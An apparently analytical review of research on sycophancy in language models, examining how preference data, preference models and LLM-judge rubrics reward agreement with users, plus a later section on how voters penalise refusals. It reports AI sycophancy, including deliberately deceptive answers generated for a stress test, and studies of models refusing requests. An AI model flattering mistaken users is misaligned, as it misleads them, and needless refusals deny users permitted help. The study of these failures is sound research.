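This rules out dependence on a small group of unusual pairs. But the test is easy to pass, because any two of the six fits share about four fifths of their data. All the pairs also come from the same crowdworkers and the same kind of conversation, so a bias common to the whole dataset would appear in every fit.

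In the second analysis, the team tested how unmeasured confounders might affect the results by removing one feature at a time and refitting the regression. Individual coefficients changed, but agreement was always among the most predictive features. Authoritativeness ranked above it in some of these tests.

Removing known features from the regression shows how much the result would change if a similarly important feature were missing. But the regression may lack several features, or one that matters more than any on the list. Length is the obvious candidate, and anyone with the data could check it by counting tokens.

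The direction of any error from leaving out length is hard to guess. In the Reddit study by Lamparth and colleagues, answers that took the user's side were shorter than the others. If the same is true of hh-rlhf and its annotators liked long answers, the omission would have understated how much they favored agreement.

### Truthfulness was rewarded too

The regression gave truthfulness a positive coefficient as well. Other things being equal, crowdworkers preferred the answer that GPT-4 considered more truthful.

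The two results are compatible because agreement and truth often go together. A user who says that Paris is the capital of France gets a truthful answer and an agreeable one at the same time. Sycophancy concerns the cases in which they conflict. If the user is wrong, the sycophantic answer scores +1 for agreement and −1 for truthfulness, so its log-odds against an otherwise equal correction are

agreement coefficient − truthfulness coefficient

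With made-up coefficients of 0.24 and 0.16, the difference is 0.08 and the sycophantic answer wins 52% of the time. If the coefficients are swapped, it wins 48% of the time. Real answers would also differ in other ways. For example, a correction may be more informative and less friendly.

Even this calculation gives agreement the same value whether the user is right or wrong, because the formula has no term to separate the two cases. Crowdworkers might have rewarded agreement strongly when they were right and punished it when they were wrong, and the regression would still have produced one positive average. Testing this would require a separate agreement coefficient for conversations in which the user was mistaken.

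The regression therefore supports the limited conclusion that these crowdworkers tended to choose answers that matched their views, even after controlling for GPT-4's judgement of truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues also make a stronger claim, based on a separate experiment, that people and preference models sometimes choose a sycophantic answer over a correct one.

### The 266 misconceptions

For this experiment the team collected 266 false claims. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and about 50 from a podcast on health and diet myths. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and a team member checked them using GPT-4 and a web search.

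They sorted the claims into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Claude 2 gave 84% of the claims less than a 5% chance of being true, so only the hardest one or two levels contain claims it rated as more likely than that.

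In each test, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The preference model used to train Claude 2 then scored three kinds of answer.

- A bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right." People wrote three of these, and the team used whichever scored highest.
- An explained correction, a paragraph in which a language model refuted the claim.
- A sycophantic answer, a paragraph in which the same language model argued for the claim. Its instructions were to deceive people subtly and persuasively. The team generated 4,096 attempts per claim and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest.

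The Claude 2 preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the claims. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest claims it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The more striking 95% figure is less informative because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single sentence, and preference models often favour longer and more detailed answers. A bare correction also gives the user little to work with. The team could have isolated agreement by comparing the bare correction with an equally bare "That sounds right to me." Without that comparison, the result mainly shows that being correct did not make up for the lack of an explanation.

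The second comparison is fairer, since both answers are paragraphs with arguments. The sycophantic answer still had an advantage, because it is the only one the team describes selecting from 4,096 attempts as the best. The experiment is best read as a stress test of the preference model against skilled deception, and Sharma and colleagues present it in similar terms.

The 45% is also imprecise, because each level contains about 33 claims, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 28% to 62%. The team warns that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Any true claims would tend to end up in the hardest level, which holds the claims Claude 2 rated most believable. One claim in that level, that processed and junk food have made human diets worse than they used to be, is at least debatable. A few such claims would make the preference model look more sycophantic than it was.

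### Agreement or persuasion

The sycophantic answers both agree with the user and argue well for something false, so the preference model may have rewarded the agreement or the persuasive argument. An experiment could separate these explanations by scoring the same pair of paragraphs after a neutral question about the claim. If the false paragraph scored just as well when the user had expressed no opinion, agreement would not have contributed to its score.

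A related test suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from the model that had been told to deceive, then selected the best one in three ways. The first used the Claude 2 preference model as it was. The second used the same model after an added exchange in which the user asked for factual accuracy regardless of their own beliefs. The third was a hypothetical perfect selector, which always picked an answer that refuted the claim if the sample contained one.

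Selecting answers with the ordinary preference model made them more truthful on average than picking at random, and adding a request for accuracy made the improvement larger. The preference model must therefore have been able to recognise some truthful answers that it passed over when the user had not asked for accuracy. This is consistent with a preference for agreement, but the request also changes the task, because a correction is more helpful to a user who asks for one.

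On the hardest claims, the perfect selector chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 attempts was truthful. The Claude 2 preference model chose one about 75% of the time. So a truthful answer was available for about three quarters of these claims, and the preference model chose one for only about a third of those.

### The crowdworkers' choices

People had similar trouble. For each misconception, five crowdworkers chose between the explained correction and the sycophantic answer, making 1,330 choices in all. They saw only the prompt and the two answers, and could not check facts online or elsewhere. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

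These crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so they were not defending their own claims. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the workers' judgements more reliable than ordinary feedback. The errors therefore suggest that people without expertise or reference material can fall for a well-written falsehood. They are weaker evidence that people enjoy being agreed with, which was the natural interpretation of the regression.

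The hh-rlhf annotators judged answers to their own messages, so they might have preferred answers that agreed with them for two reasons. They might have liked being agreed with, or they might have believed something false and chosen an answer that repeated it because they thought it was accurate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call the second motive self-agreement. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a preference model.) They conjecture that feedback from people who judge answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators. Asking both groups to judge the same answers would test this directly, but the paper does not include such a test.

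### Selection and training against the preference model

Sharma and colleagues used three measures to test the last step of the explanation, that optimising against a preference model makes an assistant more sycophantic.

- *Feedback sycophancy* is how much more positive the assistant's comments on an argument become when the user says they like it than when they say they dislike it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is how far the assistant's accuracy on factual questions shifts when the user tentatively suggests an answer.
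- *Mimicry sycophancy* is how often the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem without correcting it.

The team first used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the Claude 2 preference model picked the best from sets of increasing size. The team also applied the measures at successive points in the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and again for an older Anthropic model with its own preference model. The online summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* supplies the first result in the table.

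| Measure | Best-of-N selection | Training of Claude 2 | Training of the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose every time. Mimicry fell when the Claude 2 preference model was used to select among finished answers, but rose when Anthropic trained a model to score well on it. The starting models and prompts differed, so the effect of a preference model evidently depends on how developers use it.

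Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation made best-of-N selection consistently less sycophantic than selection with the unmodified preference model. This supports the claim that the unmodified model sometimes scored agreeable answers above truthful ones. It does not show that selection with the unmodified model increased sycophancy relative to no selection, and on two of the three measures such selection reduced sycophancy.

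Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training, such as learning from text and from example conversations, must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it during reinforcement learning, but the one used did not. The evidence supports their cautious claim that human preferences are probably part of the cause.

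### Why the results were mixed

Shapira and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these differences. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let p be the chance that the starting model agrees. After a small amount of training, the change in that chance is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

where β is the strength of the training. (It is the inverse of the β in the formula from Lamparth and colleagues, which measured a penalty.) The last factor determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. The middle factors, p × (1 − p), are largest when the starting model agrees half the time and almost vanish when it nearly always corrects the user. One preference model can therefore make some starting models more sycophantic and leave others almost unchanged, and its effect can vary from prompt to prompt.

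To see how often preference models favour agreement, the team took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' published tests and added a wrong belief held by the user. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. One would expect roughly this from any selection by score, but it shows how a preference model that favours correction on most questions can still encourage sycophancy on many others.

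A positive coefficient for agreement does not guarantee that training on the preference data will make an assistant more sycophantic. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where the user's error is glaring, they choose it only 1% of the time. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. A preference model that fitted these choices perfectly would therefore give correcting answers the higher average score, and lightly training the assistant to raise its score would make it slightly less sycophantic.

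## Whether the rewarded agreement was warranted

An annotator who prefers the answer that agrees with the user makes no mistake if the user is right. The 2023 regression on Anthropic's helpfulness data did not separate such cases from those in which the user was wrong, so its positive coefficient for agreement may partly reflect warranted agreement.

Some tests of assistants already separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept a user's correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta applied a similar distinction to preference data by grading users' claims as well as the answers.

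### Grading the claim and the answer

Their grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the main analysis. It works in three steps.

1. It finds the claims in the user's message and labels each as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable (such as "My boss yelled at me today").
2. It classifies the answer's response to each claim as one of seven types, scored from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation.
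3. Fixed rules combine the two labels. An answer that fails to challenge a claim in need of correction counts as inappropriate agreement. An answer that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

An answer can fail this test without telling the user they are right. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as inappropriate agreement because it treats a settled question as open.

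To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched the majority label on 275 answers, or 92%. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriate and wrongly flagged 24 others. On a separate set of 99 answers, it was right 93% of the time.

These checks cover only the yes-or-no flag, but the main results use the 0–6 score. For that score, the team compared three language models as graders. Any two graders matched on which answer was more agreeable, or on a tie, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Preferred answers were more agreeable on average in every dataset under all three graders, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Random errors in such labels usually make a preference look weaker than it is.

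### Small margins and many ties

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets (hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose the best of four answers, and the team split each choice into pairs.

| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
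|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Preferred answer more agreeable, ties excluded | 59% | 59% | 52% |

The team describes the preference for agreement as weak, partly because ties are the most common result in all three datasets. But in a tie both answers are equally agreeable, so it provides no evidence about whether annotators prefer agreement. When the answers differed, annotators in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. The strongest effects in the 2023 regression corresponded to about 56%, although only the regression held other features fixed.

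The team also reports that the chosen answer in Community Alignment was the single most agreeable of the four in only 5.3% of cases. That figure means little without knowing how often one answer stood out as the most agreeable. If one did in 21% of the sets, an annotator choosing at random would pick it in about 5.3% of all sets.

### Valid and invalid claims

The agreeability score does not account for whether the claim was valid, so the overall margins have the same weakness as the 2023 labels. Breaking the margins down by validity and subject comes closer to separating warranted agreement from flattery.

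| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
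| Unsupported, about the user's own character | – | – | −7.7 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits hh-rlhf well, where the margin is about 15 points for valid claims and 3.4 for invalid moral ones, but not Chatbot Arena, where invalid moral or interpersonal claims have the largest margin in the table. The researchers' example of a moral case that calls for correction is a tenant who believes that a negligent landlord deserves a flood of bad reviews from fake accounts.

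The table includes only groups with more than 100 pairs, but some may be barely above that. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 13 points for Chatbot Arena and 11 for Community Alignment. The +23.4 would still be clearly positive, but the −2.3 could easily be zero. Community Alignment's annotators also didn't consistently penalise undeserved agreement. Among those in the United States, the margin was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones.

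The margin also varied with users' openness, which the grader rates as low if they are defensive or want validation, and high if they invite criticism. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 when openness was low and +13.4 when it was high. For invalid claims from very open users, it was −3.5. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote the prompts themselves, so people who asked for criticism may have liked getting it, although a margin this small could be due to chance.

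### Pairs in which only one answer was at fault

The yes-or-no flags test the preference for undeserved agreement more directly. In hh-rlhf, only the preferred answer showed inappropriate agreement in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4%. The team considers this gap of about two points slight. The gap is similar in Chatbot Arena (10.9% against 8.8%) and almost zero in Community Alignment.

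The gaps are small mainly because both answers usually received the same flag. Leaving those pairs out gives a different impression.

| How often the faulty answer won | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one answer had inappropriate agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Only one answer had inappropriate pushback | 41% | 26% | 39% |

In hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, annotators preferred the answer with undeserved agreement more often than not, and by nearly as much as they preferred agreement in general. Each percentage comes from at least 2,500 pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the grader flags too many answers, and the human majority found about 15% of those it flagged in the validation set acceptable. If annotators tended to like such borderline answers, the 58% and 55% are too high.

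The second row shows a preference developers would want. Annotators in all three datasets tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim, and Chatbot Arena's voters did so about three-quarters of the time. Some of the overall preference for agreement must come from these cases.

### Differences between the datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets partly to how each project collected its judgements. Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they like, while annotators in a study designed to capture diverse values may think harder about what a good answer should do. The researchers recommend broader pools of annotators and suggest reweighting the data so that rewards for agreement are not concentrated in cases where users need correction.

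The explanation is plausible but untested, because the prompts also differed. Claims about the user's character or abilities appear in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in hh-rlhf. Language is probably not the reason, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7. To isolate the effect of the protocol, researchers would have to show the same answer pairs to annotators under each set of instructions.

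### No control for length

The team's preference analysis consists of comparisons within groups and repeats of those comparisons with other graders. None of it, including the appendices, controls for length or formatting. The two answers compared in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so a stronger model that was also more agreeable would add to the margin even if it won for other reasons.

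As with the 2023 regression, not controlling for length could distort the results in either direction, because agreeable answers may be longer or shorter than the rest.

One regression could address both problems:

log-odds that A wins = a × agreement + w × agreement × wrong + c × length + …

"Agreement" and "length" are differences between the two answers, and "wrong" is 1 if the user's claim is invalid and 0 otherwise. The effect of agreeing with a user who is right is a, and the effect of agreeing with one who is wrong is a + w. If a + w were positive, annotators would tend to prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user when length and the other features were equal. The 2023 regression had many controls but no term for whether the user's claim was valid. The 2026 comparison accounts for validity but does not control for any other features.

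### Judges with supportive rubrics

Many developers now use LLM judges to score answers in training, and a judge can favour agreement because of its instructions. To show this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values from a catalogue of 3,602 that AI models express in conversation. They chose values that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that prioritised its opposite.

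The team then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, under each of the 40 rubrics and another under a neutral rubric. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge used the rubric to score them from 1 to 5, and training favoured answers that scored above the average of the eight. After 1,000 steps, the team tested each model on more than 3,000 messages written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a dubious claim.

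| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed value | 36.93% |

The emphasised rubrics produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed ones, and the difference was positive for all 20 values. It was 1.07 points after 250 training steps and 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training ended. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

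About a third of the average gap comes from the suppressed rubrics, which told the judge to reward disagreement and correction. The increase over a neutral judge was 2 points, a modest effect for rubrics as explicit as the one for social harmony, which rewards answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The request to Claude Opus had not mentioned sycophancy, so the wording shows how easily a rubric for a pleasant quality can become a request for agreement.

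The team chose these values to produce an effect and acknowledges that the result does not show how common the problem is. When it repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as realistic expectations.

### Emotional validation in advice

People seeking advice often make no claim that a grader could check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, therefore defined sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. An answer can protect it by comforting and praising the user, or by avoiding blunt guidance and awkward questions about the user's assumptions.

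They used GPT-4o to label these behaviours in the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets (PRISM, UltraFeedback and one from LMSYS).

| Behaviour | Preferred compared with rejected answers |
|---|---|
| Emotional validation | More common |
| Indirect language, such as hedged suggestions | More common |
| Indirect action, such as advising the user to cope rather than change the situation | No difference |
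| Accepting the user's framing | No difference |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, but their own classification suggests a narrower reading. Of the four types of sycophancy, they describe emotional validation and indirect language as matters of expression and the other two as matters of substance. By that division, the preferred answers were gentler but no more likely to accept a user's mistaken assumptions.

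The published version of this work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), again finds that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite its results for four datasets and describe the differences as statistically significant but small.

Emotional validation is often appropriate, though Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this depends heavily on context. To separate sycophancy from ordinary kindness, they present a conflict once from each side and check whether the assistant tells both parties that they are not at fault. Models did so in 48% of cases. This check is difficult to apply to existing preference data, which seldom contain the same conflict told from both sides.

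*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth towards sycophancy. In one experiment, a language model wrote replies designed to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, indirectness and framing. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the rival test's check for an appropriate amount of validation. By the same reasoning, annotators who prefer the warmer of two answers have not necessarily rewarded flattery.

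### Whether human feedback teaches flattery

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the simple story that annotators like agreement and models therefore learn to flatter. That seems right for Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf, however, the pairs in which only one answer was at fault support a version of it. They show a modest preference for undeserved agreement and a dislike of undeserved criticism.

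The team points out that even a preference for warranted agreement can lead a preference model to favor sycophancy. Suppose that 80% of the claims in a dataset are valid, and that annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the claim is valid and 45% of the time when it is not, or 57% of the time overall. A preference model that could not distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would learn to reward agreement everywhere, even though the annotators preferred corrections when the user was wrong.

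The Meta team did not train a model on the annotators' choices in any of the three datasets, so its analysis cannot show how much sycophancy those choices would produce. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after supervised training on example conversations, and again after training on preference data.

| Measure, before → after preference training | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
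|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy, using ELEPHANT's measures | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and fell in another four. The average change across all nine was close to zero. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which suggests that preferences are not its main source.

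The result does not fully rule out human feedback as a cause of sycophancy. All three developers trained directly on preference pairs with DPO or a related method, whereas the usual explanation concerns reinforcement learning against a preference model. Supervised training also often uses example conversations from earlier chat models, which may themselves have learned to flatter from human feedback.

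Other influences on sycophancy are unrelated to annotators' choices. Placing a short profile of the user before the question had the largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral material can also make a model more sycophantic, depending on which other model generated the data. An audit of which answers annotators preferred would not detect sycophancy acquired this way.

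## Refusals and formatting in seven preference datasets

A regression on a fixed list of features can only detect preferences about the features on that list. LMSYS's first style regression did not include emoji or tone, and the 23 effects that Sharma and colleagues reported did not include length. Neither list covered refusals, in which a model declines to do what the user asks. If voters dislike refusals, that dislike will either go undetected or appear as a dislike of something that tends to accompany refusals, such as brevity.

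In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a method that derives the features from the answers themselves. They applied it to Chatbot Arena, hh-rlhf, Community Alignment, PRISM, Reddit comments with their upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the Tülu 3 model. They first removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may decide those comparisons and their method is unlikely to detect it.

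### Features from differences between answers

The first step turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per answer, then subtracted answer B's list from answer A's. The resulting list represents how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret its numbers.

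To make it readable, the team trained a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small neural network that rewrites its input as a list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the input from that list. Here the reconstruction has the form

difference between A and B ≈ z₁ × pattern 1 + z₂ × pattern 2 + … + z₃₂ × pattern 32

Training looks for the 32 patterns that give the most accurate reconstruction when only about four of the z values per pair can be nonzero. Each pattern therefore has to capture a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer using lists while the other doesn't. The z values are the features. A feature is positive when answer A has more of the property and negative when B does.

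Using 32 features was a judgement call. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were readable and distinct from one another, compared with 72 of 128. The team kept 32 because the extra features contained more duplicates and did not improve predictions of people's choices.

This step doesn't use people's choices, so the features only describe what a dataset can measure. For example, if every pair of answers contained two refusals or none, the choices could not reveal a preference about refusals. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that had to write four answers with diverse values, so they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury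 or budget options.

### Descriptions written by a language model

In the second step, GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference between the answers in a short phrase, such as "refuses user's request". A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, judged which answer in each of 300 other pairs with the feature active the phrase fitted better. The correlation between these judgments and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. The team tried five descriptions per feature, kept the best, and dropped the feature if the correlation was not statistically significant.

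On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, but only 4.9 did when the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary.

However, with 300 pairs, a correlation of only about 0.18 is significant, even after correcting for testing 32 features. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in its feature. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because GPT-5 mini could only answer "A", "B" or "neither". Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples of each feature.

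The refusal feature in the Arena data only loosely matches explicit refusals. It is active in 16% of pairs, but the team's language model search found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. So in at least 45% of the pairs where the feature is active, neither answer explicitly refused. Some of those answers may have been evasive or only partly helpful.

### The effect on win rate

The third step is a separate logistic regression for each feature. It uses only the pairs in which that feature is active:

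P(evaluator prefers A) = sigmoid( a + b × D + c × difference in word count )

D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does. The reported effect is the average change in predicted probability when D goes from 0 to 1 and word counts stay the same.

This scale makes effects look larger than the one in earlier sections does. Because the team randomly assigned the answers to positions A and B, an effect of −31 points means that the refusing answer has about a 35% chance of winning and its rival about 65%, not that refusing lowers the chance from 50% to 19%. The strongest effects in the Sharma regression, which raised the chance of winning to about 56%, would be 12 points on this scale.

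| Dataset | Feature | Effect (points) | Approximate chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 40% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 43% |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 43% |
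| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 33% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |

Arena voters and hh-rlhf annotators have opposite preferences about whether a model should refuse harmful requests. The difference in tasks may explain much of this, since some of the hh-rlhf comparisons were collected specifically to teach harmlessness. Developers often mix preference datasets for training, and a model trained on both of these would get contradictory feedback about when to refuse.

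Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so rows from different datasets don't measure exactly the same thing. For a fairer comparison, GPT-5 mini labelled 12 general features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, and the differences remained. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and the Arena but less likely in hh-rlhf. An informal tone also helped on the Arena, but it was the most disliked of the 12 features in PRISM.

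### Lists and individual taste

A preference for formatting appears in most of the datasets, but not all annotators share it. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the team could estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator. The coefficient for prose instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable features. By this estimate, 18% of annotators prefer prose, even though the overall result strongly favours lists.

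This is better evidence of individual taste than the personal rankings in Gârbacea and colleagues' Arena study, because the model separates real differences between annotators from chance variation in each person's choices. The team also split the annotators into two random halves, and the most divisive features were largely the same in both. But adjusting the formatting coefficient alone to an annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by only about 1%.

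### Overlapping features

Each regression includes one feature, with word count as the only control, so the effects in the table overlap and cannot be added together. Answers that refuse are usually also cautious, so the −31 and −21 points must partly count the same lost votes. Controlling for word count may not fully separate refusal from length either, because refusals are usually much shorter than the answers they compete with, and few pairs are close enough in length to show the effect of refusing alone.

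Movva and colleagues also put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions. Of these 50 features, 47 remained significant, although the paper does not give their effect sizes. In the Arena data, voters still disliked answers that avoided sexual content when the team controlled for the refusal feature and when it removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so this preference is not just a dislike of being refused.

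None of these regressions controls for which model wrote each answer, so some of the 19 points for Markdown may be due to other strengths of the models that use it most. This may be one reason the Arena's own style regression, which does control for model identity, found only small coefficients for formatting. The omission of coding and mathematics questions could be another reason.

Other research supports the finding on refusals. Pasch (2025) had already measured them, using a classifier trained to recognise refusals in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won less often than both ordinary answers and refusals on technical grounds. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives the win rates as 36% for the baseline and 8% for ethical refusals. (The baseline is probably below 50% because ties count as wins for neither side.) The drop is steeper than Movva and colleagues found, perhaps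 because their feature includes many answers that did not really refuse.

Pasch made no causal adjustment, but Kireyev's study comes closer to an experiment. Language models' output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers. Among 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, refusals significantly lowered that rate in seven, by 3 to 17 points, and had no clear effect in the other six. This suggests that refusals put some users off, but sending another message doesn't necessarily mean a user liked the response. In one of the six, for example, Kireyev attributes an apparent increase to persistent users retrying the refused request.

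### Predictions, and a feature the method missed

Movva and colleagues tested how much of people's choices the discovered features explain by using all of a dataset's features together to predict the winner. They compared these predictions with those of a preference model trained from Llama 3.2 3B. They measured both by AUC, the probability of ranking a random win above a random loss, which is 0.5 for guessing.

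| AUC | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment | hh-rlhf | PRISM | Reddit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered features | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 0.717 | 0.672 |
| Trained preference model | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| Share of the preference model's gain over guessing | 93% | 70% | 30% | 77% | 65% | 67% |

On the Arena data, 32 features predict votes almost as well as the preference model, but on hh-rlhf they recover less than a third of that model's advantage. Sharma and colleagues did better with a fixed list of features, which matched a large preference model on the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf.

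A likely reason is that GPT-4 read the user's message when it labelled the features on the fixed list, while the embeddings here cover only the answers. Whether an answer is relevant, or agrees with the user, depends on what the user wrote. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors in the Sharma regression, but none of the 24 readable features that Movva and colleagues found in hh-rlhf describes it. Adding information about how the prompt and answer relate raised the embeddings' AUC on hh-rlhf from 0.647 to 0.674. This fits the explanation but closes only part of the gap.

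Automatic discovery also misses some preferences, and a researcher who relied on it alone might have concluded that hh-rlhf contained no preference for agreement. *From Weights to Words* (2026) therefore looks for dimensions that such methods miss, by having language models condense written reasons into a few named dimensions. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects instead that the features are found without using people's choices, so they may not be the ones that matter to those choices. It also objects that each feature usually has the same weight for every prompt.

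Discovery can still find preferences that other methods miss. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that would explain individual choices. Its ten leading principles for the Arena data were broader, such as addressing the request with creativity and clarity, and included neither the preference for unsafe answers nor the one for Markdown.

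### Swapping the labels

The refusal coefficient shows that refusals tend to lose Arena votes. Movva and colleagues changed those votes to test whether the votes affect a preference model.

1. They ranked the Arena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature. At the top were pairs in which one answer refused and the other often supplied unsafe content, which voters had usually preferred.
2. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the top pairs.
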